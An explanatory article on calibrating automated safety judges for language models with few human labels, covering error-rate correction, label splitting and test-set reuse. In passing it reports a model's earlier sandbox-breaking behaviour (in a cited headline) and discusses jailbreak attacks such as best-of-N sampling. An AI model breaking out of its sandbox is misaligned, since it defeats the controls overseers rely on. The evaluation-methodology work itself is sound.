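# Calibrating automated safety metrics for language models from a small, continuing supply of human labels

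## What a safety metric measures and what it means to calibrate one

Developers of language models need to know how often their models do harm, but they cannot pay people to read every output. They therefore have a second model, the judge, read most of the outputs and mark each one harmful or acceptable. The judge may be a general language model following written instructions, or a classifier that the developer trained for the job. A safety metric is a number that summarises how safely a model behaves, such as the share of its responses that are harmful, and developers usually compute it from the judge's verdicts. Judges make mistakes, which people can measure and address by labelling a small number of the same outputs themselves. This is usually called "calibration", a word that covers at least three different activities.

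### From prompts to a percentage

To compute a safety metric, a developer collects prompts from a written test set or live traffic, runs them through the model, and passes each response to the judge for a verdict. The metric is the fraction of responses that receive a given verdict.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives typical figures. Anthropic sends the model single harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and reports the harmless response rate, the share of prompts where the response did not facilitate the requested harm. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places ahead of the conversation) and 99.53% with the system prompt used on claude.ai. The corresponding harmful-response rates are 5.33% and 0.47%, so the same model's rate is about eleven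 times higher without the system prompt, even if every response was graded correctly.

The wrongful-refusal rate is the share of benign prompts that the model declines to answer. Anthropic calls it over-refusal, and Fable 5.1 scored 0% and 0.34% in the same two settings. Developers report it next to the harm figure because a model that refused everything would have a perfect harmless response rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, also reports both.

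People who try to break models measure their results by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack technique obtains a harmful response. By the usual convention, an attack on a request counts as successful if at least one response is flagged, however many attempts the attacker made. This makes the metric very sensitive to false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, an attacker who collects 100 harmless responses to one request has a 99.4% chance of being credited with a success.

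*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers at the Technical University of Munich and Mila, examines 6,642 responses from attacks on four open models, all of which an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. Human labellers found 1,437 of the responses harmful, about 22%. One of the attacks, best-of-N, samples up to 10,000 responses to randomly altered versions of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate by the raw count and the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. Because they labelled only flagged responses, the 22% helps show how far to trust a flag but not how many harmful responses the judge missed.

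All of this presupposes a human standard, which has to be chosen. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* scored willingness to comply, so malicious code that would not run could still count as harmful. Anthropic's single-turn grading, which it describes as "deliberately conservative", flagged many responses that actively discouraged drug use, because they also contained procedural detail. A judge built for one of these standards will score poorly against the other. Many outputs are unclear under any standard. In an audit for *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters sorted 240 responses into safe, ambiguous and harmful. After they settled their disagreements, only 132 were clearly safe or clearly harmful. The raters had oversampled responses on which automatic judges disagreed, so the share of unclear responses is probably smaller in ordinary traffic.

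### One example, with numbers

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 responses a week, and people would label 300 of them harmful if they read them all under an agreed rule. The harm rate, which statisticians call prevalence, is then 3%. The judge has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the harmful responses, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it passes 95% of the acceptable ones. Together with the totals, these two rates determine every count in the table.

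| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful by the human standard | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Acceptable by the human standard | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| Total | 755 | 9,245 | 10,000 |

The flag rate, the share of outputs that the judge marks harmful, is 7.55%. A developer who publishes it as the harm rate overstates the harm by a factor of two and a half. Nearly two thirds of the flags are wrong, and the judge misses 30 harmful responses. Overall agreement is nearly useless for measuring a judge when harms are rare. This judge agrees with people on 94.85% of the responses, but a judge that passed everything would agree with them on 97%.

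The general relation is

flag rate = sensitivity × harm rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − harm rate)

or here 0.90 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.97 = 0.0755. The second term does the damage, since 5% of a very large group is more than 90% of a small one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through the same algebra for judges that grade answers correct or incorrect. They show that the raw share is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. The crossing point is at (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). For the judge in the example that is 0.05 / 0.15, or one third, so this judge would understate the harm if more than a third of the responses were harmful.

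Published checks have found that some judges overcount harmful responses and others undercount them. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a method for making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, compared its judge with annotators who labeled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge flagged 226 responses as harmful, while the annotators found 186, with 43 false alarms and three misses by the judge. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of attacks on language models, two safety experts checked 270 responses and found that the judge had missed 26 harmful ones and wrongly flagged about 10. The paper warns that its attack success rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

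The false negative rate in that second check is also easy to misread. The paper's figure of 9.6% is 26 missed violations out of all 270 responses, though the paper describes it as one violation in ten missed. The stated precision of 94.4% implies that the experts found roughly 194 responses harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of them. Sensitivity is calculated over the harmful outputs and specificity over the acceptable ones, so anyone who uses an "error rate" from a paper should check its denominator.

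A judge that stays the same can still understate an improvement in safety. A wrong level would matter less if the trend were right, and some developers probably assume it is because the judge is off by the same amount every week. But if a new version of the assistant halves the harm rate, from 3% to 1.5%, and the judge doesn't change, the flag rate falls only from 7.55% to about 6.3%. The direction is right, but a 50% improvement shows up as 17% because the false alarms, which would be 5% even with zero harm, hardly change.

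### Three things people call calibration

One meaning of calibration is correcting the total without changing any individual verdict. The developer estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set (outputs that have both a human label and a judge verdict) and uses them to correct the published rate from 7.55% to about 3%. The judge still passes the same 30 harmful responses and flags the same 485 acceptable ones.

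Statisticians more often use "calibrated" to mean that scores match probabilities. Many judges produce a score between 0 and 1 as well as a verdict, and the scores are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the responses scored 0.8 are harmful. Guardrails, which are judges used to block or allow inputs or outputs, are often poorly calibrated in this sense. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that several guard models gave overconfident scores, especially under jailbreak attacks or on responses from unfamiliar models. Even calibrated scores may not help separate harmful responses from harmless ones. In the running example, a judge that scored every response 0.03 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which responses to review.

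By "calibration", software vendors mostly mean changing the judge until it agrees with people. LangChain's *How to Calibrate LLM-as-a-Judge*, from a company that makes tools for language-model applications, uses the word for collecting human corrections, adding them to the judge's prompt as examples and tracking agreement over time. Retraining a classifier on its confirmed mistakes is also calibration in this sense.

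Which of these a developer needs depends on the decision.

- To publish a harm rate, or to check it against a limit, correcting the total is enough. The individual verdicts can stay as bad as they are, provided that people have measured how bad.
- To set a blocking threshold by weighing costs, the scores have to mean something. If letting a harmful response out is 20 times as costly as blocking an acceptable one, the guardrail should block whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. That rule is worthless if a score of 0.05 does not mean 5%.
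- To block or allow single requests well, the verdicts themselves have to be right, and for a judge that separates harmful from acceptable poorly that means changing the judge. On attacks against one model, the scores of a judge that *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined ranked harmful responses above harmless ones between 48% and 64% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. No threshold rescues scores like those.

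The guardrails on Anthropic's Fable models show how easily these questions are confused. They block high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research tasks, and Anthropic then answers with a different model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and says that the safeguards are as robust as before. The 55% is a change in a flag rate. In the running example, a fall of that size would leave about 340 flags. These could be all 270 true ones plus 70 false alarms, which would be a fine result. They could also be about 120 true ones and 220 false alarms, which would mean that the guardrail now misses most of the harm. Evidence from labels or attacks is therefore needed to show whether the safeguards are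 as robust as before.

### Where the methods come from

Correcting the total is the oldest of these practices. Lee and colleagues credit the formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978), who used it to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. Content moderation contributed active learning, in which the current classifier helps pick what people label next. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI ran it on live traffic. Since about 2024, vendors have sold the loop of correction and adjustment as a product. Early examples include the feature Chase (2024) announced for LangChain's LangSmith platform in *Aligning LLM-as-a-Judge with Human Preferences*. Another vendor, Galileo, calls its version "Continuous Learning via Human Feedback".

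### The cycle

Put together, the work repeats in roughly this order:

1. The judge grades the week's outputs.
2. The developer draws a sample of them for people to read, at random or by some rule.
3. People label the sample, preferably without seeing the judge's verdicts.
4. The developer uses the labels to correct the reported rate, to change the judge, or both.
5. If the judge has changed, the developer checks it on a test set, labelled outputs that had no part in the change.
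6. The judge goes back into service, and the next round begins.

Calibration has to be repeated because of drift. Users bring new kinds of requests, the developer updates the model, the judge's supplier updates the judge, and people revise what they count as harmful. Any of these changes can make last month's estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity wrong.

Products start at different points in the cycle, which affects how their labels can be used. In Splunk's Autotune, reviewers look through the judge's results, flag the wrong ones, and enter the right value with an explanation. The software then rewrites the judge's prompt, which the reviewers test before publishing. Labels collected by looking for mistakes can help improve a judge, but they can't show how often it errs, because nobody sampled the verdicts that looked fine. LangChain describes a different order for its tool,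 in which users choose outputs, have an expert label them, and then test the judge's prompt against the labels. Those labels can be used to estimate error rates if the outputs were chosen at random.

Splunk also keeps each version of the judge and can recompute old results with the new one, which helps separate changes in the judge from changes in the assistant. Suppose a better judge prompt raises the specificity in the running example from 95% to 97% and changes nothing else. The flag rate drops from 7.55% to 5.61%, and on a chart the assistant appears to have become safer that week.

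### Why labels are few

With 10,000 human labels a week, nobody would need an automated judge. The supply is small partly because the people best suited to labelling are busy. Willison (2024), in *30th October 2024*, passes on advice from Hamel Husain, who writes about evaluating AI products, to find one domain expert and have that person answer yes or no with a written critique each time, since one person's verdicts are more consistent than several people's. This is sensible advice for consistency, but it limits the supply of labels to what one person has time to produce. Even *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which labelled 2,370 responses in-house and another 4,272 through a commercial platform, considered it too expensive to label the responses that its judge had passed.

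Each label is less informative when harm is rare. A random sample of 200 responses from the running example contains about six harmful ones, which give only a very rough estimate of sensitivity. Real harms can be far rarer than 3%. Markov and colleagues found that 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful content with threats. At those rates, finding 50 examples by random sampling would take about 125,000 labels for self-harm and nearly 300,000 for threatening hateful content.

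Labellers read descriptions of self-harm, sexual abuse and violence, and this material takes up a larger share of their day as the developer gets better at finding harmful outputs for them to label. Anthropic's contracts with the platforms that supply its crowd workers include wellness standards. A developer who takes such standards seriously will also limit how much of this material one person reads in a week, even when more labels would improve the statistics.

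## Collecting the first labels and keeping some back for testing

A developer uses the first few hundred human labels to find where the judge goes wrong and how often, and later to check whether a change has improved it. One label can't serve all of these purposes, because once the developer has adjusted the judge to get a particular output right, its correct verdict on that output is very little evidence that it will get others right. The developer therefore has to divide the labels before changing the judge.

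### Definition, sample and blind labelling

Labelling starts from a written definition of harm, and most of the work goes into borderline cases, such as malicious code that would not run. Two people can find these cases by labelling the same 30 outputs separately and discussing every difference. They then add each ruling to the definition, next to the example that prompted it. Some differences will remain after discussion and need separate methods.

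The sample should be mostly random, because only a random sample represents the responses the judge scores in deployment. In the running example, however, a random sample contains very few harmful responses, so the developer adds known harmful cases from past incidents, user reports and deliberate attacks, and records where each case came from.

The added cases distort any figure that depends on how common harm is. Databricks' *Align judges with humans*, a guide for users of the company's data platform, recommends that at least 30% of the examples have poor ratings. That is reasonable for teaching a judge, but in a set where 30% of outputs are harmful, about 89% of the example judge's flags would be right, compared with only 36% in the assistant's real traffic. The judge may also do worse on harmful outputs that nobody noticed, so sensitivity measured on known cases is probably too high.

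People should label without seeing the judge's verdict. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers assign themes to excerpts from community conversations, some with GPT-4's suggestions on screen and some without. For each excerpt, the researchers kept the labels that at least three of five people had chosen. GPT-4's own labels had an average F1 score of 0.47 when compared with the unaided labels, and 0.79 when compared with the labels of people who had seen its suggestions (F1 combines precision with the share of correct labels that the model finds, and 1 is perfect). The suggestions did not save any time. The effect on safety labels could be smaller, because themes in conversations are more open to interpretation than many safety questions, and experts may resist suggestions better than crowdworkers.

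Some tools make blind labelling awkward. MLflow, an open-source toolkit, has a review screen that shows any existing judge assessments beside the output, as its guide *Judge Alignment* describes. The simplest way to avoid this is to have people enter their labels before the judge runs, which MLflow also allows.

Rechecking only the disagreements also inflates the judge's measured agreement with humans. *DailySafe* (2026), a test of safety in everyday conversations with images, audited 300 random conversations and found that the judge matched the human safety verdict on 269 of them, or 89.7%. It calculated this figure after inspecting the disagreements case by case. With yes-or-no labels, this can only raise agreement, because nobody revisits the cases where the judge and the human made the same mistake. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well would remove much of the bias.

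Labellers should also write a reason for each label, even if only a line. When a person marks a response harmful and the judge passes it, the judge may have missed a paragraph, or the person may have read the rule differently. The reason helps the developer see whether to fix the judge or the definition.

### Teaching, calibration and test sets

The developer then divides the labels into three sets:

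- The teaching set is for changing the judge. Its outputs can go into the judge's prompt as examples or into its training data, and the person improving the judge can read them as often as they like.
- The calibration set is for estimating the error rates of the judge in service, in order to correct the published harm rate.
- The test set is for deciding whether a new version of the judge should replace the old one.

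A developer needs separate calibration and test sets, even though both are used to measure errors. If the developer tries five versions of the judge on one set and keeps the best, that version's score there is probably too high, and a harm rate corrected with that score will be wrong too. The developer can also reuse a separate calibration set after changing the judge, by running the new version on the same outputs and comparing it with the same human labels.

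Keeping the teaching set separate from the test set matters even when the judge learns only from examples in its prompt. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) reports a search over prompts that contained zero, two, four or eight examples from the same set used to choose between the prompts. In a task with nonsense labels, the prompts that reused more of these examples scored higher on that set but poorly on examples held back from the search. In an easier task, every prompt scored perfectly on both, so reuse is not always harmful. MLflow's quick-start code passes all 15 labelled examples to the program that rewrites the judge, so a developer who follows it has no labelled examples left for testing.

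A developer with fewer than about 100 labels should probably leave the judge unchanged and use every label to estimate its errors.

Outputs that resemble each other have to go in the same set, either teaching or test. If someone sends 20 rewordings of one jailbreak and the developer splits them at random, the judge can learn the wording from the teaching set and recognise it in the test set. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured a similar effect for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets. On test prompts from the same datasets as the training data, one classifier ranked malicious prompts above benign ones 99.7% of the time. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and trained on the others, the figure fell to 91.2%. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier could do well just by recognising a dataset's style.

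Developers should therefore keep related items, such as all the turns of a conversation or all the variants of an attack, in the same set. Even then, 20 variants of one attack in the test set provide much less information than 20 independent items, and may provide little more than a single item.

### What a given number of labels can show

If a judge gets five out of five verdicts right, its true accuracy could still be as low as 55%. A judge with that accuracy would get five in a row right about one time in 20, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. More generally, after *n* correct verdicts out of *n*, the one-sided 95% lower bound on accuracy is 0.05^(1/*n*). The table gives this bound and the equivalent for a judge that gets 90% of the verdicts right.

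| Labels | Lower bound if all are right | Lower bound if 90% are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | – |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 20 | 86% | 72% |
| 50 | 94% | 80% |
| 100 | 97% | 84% |
| 300 | 99% | 87% |

These figures assume independent items drawn at random from the relevant group. Only harmful outputs count toward the sample size for sensitivity. Databricks sets a minimum of ten examples for adjusting a judge and recommends 50 to 100. If 30% of ten examples are negative, a developer has three harmful outputs. A judge that catches all three could have a true sensitivity of 37%.

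### How published evaluations checked their judges

Several safety evaluations from 2025 and 2026 each report a check against 40 to 300 human-labelled items. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an Anthropic tool that generates test scenarios for a chosen behaviour and scores the resulting transcripts. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) covers models that answer from retrieved documents, and *MUSE* (2026) is a platform for safety tests that mix text with other media. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compares responses to differently worded versions of harmful requests, some in Chinese.

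| Evaluation | Human-labelled items | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 40 | Rank correlation 0.86 |
| *RAG-Safety-Bench* | 100 | 95–96%, kappa 0.90–0.92 |
| *MUSE* | 140 | Kappa 0.61 |
| *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* | 185 | Kappa 0.86 |
| *DailySafe* | 300 | 89.7% |

Cohen's kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond what they would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge in the running example agrees with people on 94.85% of responses, but its kappa is only about 0.49, because both the judge and the people pass nearly everything and would agree about 90% of the time by chance.

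Gupta and colleagues labelled their transcripts after they had finished designing the judge's instructions, so the labels did not influence the design. They then compared 11 models as judges. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 0.86, and the runner-up scored 0.75. Picking the best of 11 models on 40 transcripts probably inflates the winner's score a little.

How well a judge agrees with people also depends on the question it is given. The judge in *RAG-Safety-Bench* compared each response with a summary of the expected unsafe answer, which is easier than deciding from scratch whether a response is harmful. *MUSE* started with 170 items, but content-policy blocks left 30 without a usable verdict from the judge. If those included the worst responses, the check left out the cases that matter most. Two people who labelled the same 50 items agreed with a kappa of 0.56, about the same as the judge's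 agreement with people. The annotator for *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* worked without seeing the judge's labels, which makes the paper's figure of 0.86 more convincing than a similar figure from an annotator who could see them.

Percentage agreement on its own can hide a weak judge. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a study of harmful responses from models acting as counsellors, the judge agreed with two experts and their consensus on 78% to 87% of the items, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a judge that failed its check outright. On most of the questions, a small local model agreed with the author on 54 hand-labelled results about as often as a judge that always gave the same answer, even though its prompt included the expected behaviour for each item. The author concluded that the result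 supported checking judges before use, but did not support using this one.

### Testing an update

To test an update, the developer runs the old and new judges on the same test set and compares their verdicts item by item. Suppose accuracy on 50 items rises from 80% to 90%, because the new judge fixed seven errors and introduced two. On the other 41 items the judges were both right or both wrong, so those items can't show which judge is better. If the judges were equally good, each of the nine changed verdicts would be as likely to be a fix as a new error. The chance of a split at least as uneven as seven to two, in either direction, is then the same as for nine coin tosses:

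p = 2 × (36 + 9 + 1) / 2⁹ = 0.18

A ten-point gain on 50 items is therefore compatible with no improvement. The same proportions on 200 items give 28 fixes and eight new errors, and p is about 0.001. For p to fall below the usual 0.05, an update must fix at least six items if it introduces no errors, eight if it introduces one, and ten if it introduces two.

The vendors' guides don't include this step. The sample code from both MLflow and Databricks subtracts the old accuracy from the new one and reports the difference as the improvement.

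Even researchers who are careful about small samples can read too much into them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that revises AI agents automatically and releases only the overall pass rate on held-out cases. Most of its test suites had four to eight such cases, and the researchers acknowledged that those results showed little. They defended one result, in which the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. But the held-out gain is a net of only two cases, and even if the revision fixed two cases and broke none, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.5.

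Developers can compare two yes-or-no judges using fewer labels if they first run both on a large unlabelled sample. Where the judges disagree, exactly one is right, so people need to label only a random selection of the disagreements. In the 200-item example, 36 labels would have given the same test result. Those labels would not show how accurate either judge is, because nobody would have checked the cases where the two agreed.

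A judge with higher overall accuracy can also be worse. This would be true if the seven fixes all corrected false alarms, the two new errors were both missed harms, and a missed harm is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Fixes and new errors should therefore be counted separately for harmful and acceptable outputs.

### How a test set wears out

A test set becomes less reliable as a developer keeps using it to make decisions. Suppose that none of 20 rewrites improves the judge, and the developer accepts any that passes a test with a 5% false-pass rate. If the tests were independent, the developer would have a 64% chance of accepting at least one. Picking the best of several versions also inflates the measured accuracy. If ten judges were each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, the best score on 50 items would average about 88%. Both problems would arise even with fresh items for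 every round. Reusing items adds a third problem, because each rewrite builds on what passed before, and the judge gradually fits the quirks of the test set even if nobody reads its contents.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, tested this on a system in which a language model proposed changes to a classification program over 200 rounds. With some existing rules for accepting changes, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements, compared with none under the researchers' own rule, REUSE. Under REUSE, the proposer learns only which change passed, and the required evidence grows with every round and every acceptance. The extra caution made little difference to the final programs, which came within 0.04 percentage points of the best rival's.

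That experiment used test sets of at least 2,000 items, and the same rule is barely usable on 50. A judge that gets 80% of 50 items right makes only ten errors. With one candidate per round, an overall error limit of 5% and half of that limit allotted to the test, the first update has to fix eight errors and introduce none to be accepted. The twelfth update, after three acceptances, would have to fix 25.

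Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, work out how many labels repeated testing needs. For an estimate within ε of the true accuracy and a failure probability of δ, their basic formula is

n = −ln δ / (2ε²)

One test with a margin of ten points and a 5% chance of failure needs about 150 labels. Twelve tests on the same set need about 275 if the developer never sees the results. If the developer sees pass or fail each time, the set must be large enough to allow for 2¹² possible sequences of results, which takes about 570 labels. Hiding the results saves about half the labels, but someone other than the developer then has to decide what goes live. Once a test set has reached its planned number of uses, the system requests a new one and releases the old one to the developers. Renggli and colleagues considered 30,000 to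 60,000 labels a month practical, at two seconds per label. The unaided crowdworkers in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues averaged 54 seconds per excerpt, a speed at which 30,000 labels would take about 450 hours.

Tuning on the test set may often do less harm than the theory suggests. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and compared choosing their settings on a validation set with choosing them on the test set. Using the test set inflated the scores, but for 20 of the 24 combinations of model and task in their main results, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The rankings of models hardly changed. This is reassuring for large test sets and general settings such as the learning rate, but less so for a judge with a 50-item test set, because luck plays a larger part and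 a developer can rewrite the judge's instructions to suit individual items.

A small team could reasonably decide in advance to replace its test set after five or ten decisions and move the old labels to the teaching set. It should replace the set sooner if anyone has used its items to improve the judge, or if traffic has changed so much that the items no longer resemble it.

### Accepting and reversing a change

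*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber applies many of these precautions. The guardrail is a language model that checks requests to Uber's customer-facing assistants, and the assistants' replies, against lists of permitted and prohibited purposes. Uber improves it mainly by rewriting the lists. A newly observed attack or a confirmed error can start an investigation, but nothing changes the live policy automatically.

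Before anyone proposes a change, Uber divides the examples into a discovery pool and held-out validation pools. It keeps near-duplicates, related conversations and variants from the same attack campaign in the same pool, and caps the number of examples per source so that no one person dominates the sample. For live traffic without labels, a stronger model gives its own verdict without seeing the guardrail's. Independent adjudicators then settle the disagreements and check a sample of the agreements, since both models may make the same mistake.

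A separate program groups the errors in the discovery pool and drafts new wording for the lists. It cannot change labels, approve its own draft or edit the live policy. The draft must meet thresholds set in advance on all three validation pools: one of clear-cut cases, one of attacks and difficult boundary cases, and one of examples from live traffic. An update that stops more attacks by blocking too many ordinary customers should therefore fail.

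A human reviewer has to approve every activation. The new policy first runs in shadow mode, grading sampled live traffic without blocking anything, and then takes effect for a limited share of traffic. Uber uses the same frozen copy of the policy throughout and keeps the previous policy, so it can stop the rollout and switch back if something gets worse.

The published evidence for the guardrail is good, though it is stronger for the first revision than for later ones. On a benchmark of 2,000 messages, one round of rewriting raised accuracy from 93.2% to 95.9%, but the researchers had studied the errors on those same messages. They then split the benchmark to score each version on messages that had not informed it, and the revised version scored 96.0% on the unseen half. Reusing the messages seems to have done little harm here, although about 17% of the messages in the main part of the benchmark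 are repeats, so some copies may have ended up on both sides of the split. In a three-way split, a further revision raised accuracy from 96.1% to 96.7%. The gain is about four messages in parts of roughly 670, and the researchers scored each version on different messages, so it could easily be chance.

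## Correcting the reported rate without changing the judge

A developer with a few hundred human labels can correct the running example's flag rate of 7.55% to close to the true 3%, but how well this works depends heavily on the method. With 200 labels, the methods with trustworthy margins of error have 95% margins ranging from about two to about four percentage points. Two well-known methods do worse than using the human labels alone.

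All of these methods treat the human label as correct, so disagreement among annotators is a separate problem.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Collecting the terms that contain the harm rate in the earlier formula for the flag rate gives

flag rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × harm rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the harm rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

harm rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

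In the example, the corrected rate is (0.0755 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0255 / 0.85 = 0.03. The numerator subtracts the 5% flag rate that the judge would produce even if no outputs were harmful. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and acceptable outputs equally often, in which case no correction is possible.

When harm is rare, errors in the specificity affect the corrected rate much more than errors in the sensitivity. If the calibration set puts the specificity at 94% when it is really 95%, the corrected rate drops from 3% to 1.85%. Underestimating the sensitivity by one point moves it only to 3.04%. With 150 acceptable outputs in the calibration set, the judge will wrongly flag 12 or more of them about 7% of the time, and the formula then gives a harm rate below zero, which the developer has to report as zero.

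Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate. Write F for the flag rate, H for the harm rate, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, *n* for the number of outputs that only the judge has graded, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ for the numbers of acceptable and harmful outputs in the calibration set. Then

variance = [F(1 − F)/*n* + (1 − H)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + H² Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

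With 10,000 graded outputs and a calibration set of 150 acceptable and 50 harmful ones, the three terms in the brackets are about 0.000007, 0.000298 and 0.000002. Dividing their sum by 0.85² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.06 points, or a 95% margin of ±4.0 points. Grading ten million outputs instead of 10,000 would leave the margin at ±4.0, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 150 acceptable outputs.

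The 200 labels could therefore be split better. For judges with few errors, Lee and colleagues derive the approximate rule

*m*₀ ≈ (1/F − 1) × √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)] × *m*₁

They suggest labelling a pilot of perhaps ten outputs of each kind to estimate rough error rates, then using the rule to divide the remaining labels between the two kinds. In the example, the rule gives 179 acceptable and 21 harmful outputs, which reduces the margin to ±3.7. The rule uses the flag rate in place of the harm rate, and here the flag rate is two and a half times the harm rate. Minimising the variance formula directly gives about 192 and 8, for a margin of ±3.6. A plain random sample of 200 contains about 194 and 6, so a developer who wants only the corrected total has little reason to search for extra harmful examples.

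A margin of ±4.0 points around 3% includes zero. The small-sample interval that Lee and colleagues recommend, which adds one success and one failure to each error-rate count, runs from 0 to about 6.5% here. That is still less misleading than the raw figure, because treating the judge as perfect would give 7.55% with a margin of ±0.5 points, which is far from the true rate.

### What happened in tests

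Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, using 1,000 graded items, 200 calibration items and 21 different true rates. Over 10,000 repetitions, the uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time at every true rate.

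They also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous responses. They estimated the win rates of six models over 100 random splits, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random tenth of the votes for calibration. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for every model. The intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide and contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time.

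Corrected rates are not always better for ranking models. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw win rates never put all six models in the right order, while the corrected rates did in 37% of the splits. With GPT-4.1, however, the raw order was right in 86% of the splits and the corrected order in only 46%. The raw ranking was already good, so the correction mostly added noise. Correction helped again when the calibration share was raised to 40%, with the corrected order right in 75% of the splits and the raw order in 61%.

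The method extends to judges that grade severity on a scale. Instead of two error rates, the developer estimates how often outputs of each true grade receive each possible grade, and inverts the resulting table. Lee and colleagues simulated a six-grade scale with a judge biased towards the middle grades. The judge assigned about 312 of 1,000 items to a grade whose true count was 250, and the correction reduced the estimate to about 265. Correction would be harder on a harm scale, because the most severe grade may have hardly any labelled examples.

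### When human labels alone do better

Anyone with 200 human labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of a random sample that people found harmful. That estimate has a variance of H(1 − H)/200, which gives a margin of ±2.4 points when the harm rate H is 3%, much narrower than Rogan–Gladen's ±3.7.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction wins, assuming that the judge has graded an unlimited number of outputs. For a large random calibration set and a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both *q*, the true rate has to lie within

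√[1/2 − 1/(4(2*q* − 1)²)]

of one half. Setting the lower end of that range to 0.03 and solving for *q*:

0.47² = 1/2 − 1/(4(2*q* − 1)²)

(2*q* − 1)² = 1 / (4 × 0.2791) = 0.896

*q* = 0.973

At a harm rate of 3%, the judge must score about 97% on both measures before Rogan–Gladen does better than human labels alone, and at 1% it must score about 99%. As a rule of thumb, the judge's error rate has to be lower than the harm rate. If *q* is below about 85%, human labels alone do better at every harm rate.

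None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues placed on this map for Chatbot Arena met the condition at any win rate, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of paired responses, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge. People often disagree about which of two decent answers is better, so judges may do better on clear-cut harms. But harms are usually much rarer than wins, which makes the condition stricter.

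Correction helps more on adversarial test sets. Suppose the same judge grades responses to deliberate attacks, and 30% of those responses are harmful. With human labels on 200 randomly sampled responses, the labels alone estimate the harmful rate to within ±6.4 points, while Rogan–Gladen estimates it to within ±4.1. A developer could sensibly use the correction for attack success rates and avoid it for ordinary traffic.

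### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a newer method that does not estimate sensitivity or specificity at all. People label a random sample, and the developer adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts to the judge's overall rate:

harm rate = flag rate on all outputs + average of (human label − judge verdict) on the labelled sample

In a typical sample of 200 from the example, people mark 3% harmful and the judge flags 7.55%. The average difference, human label minus judge label, is −4.55 points, so the corrected rate is 7.55 − 4.55 = 3%.

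*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased at any sample size and proves that its variance is smaller than Rogan–Gladen's in large samples. In the example, its margin is ±3.1 points, which is still worse than with human labels alone, because the judge is wrong more often than the assistant is harmful. Prediction-powered inference requires the developer to estimate the judge's disagreements with people, which occur on more than 5% of outputs, whereas only 3% of outputs are harmful. At rates this low, the more common event has the wider margin for the same number of human labels.

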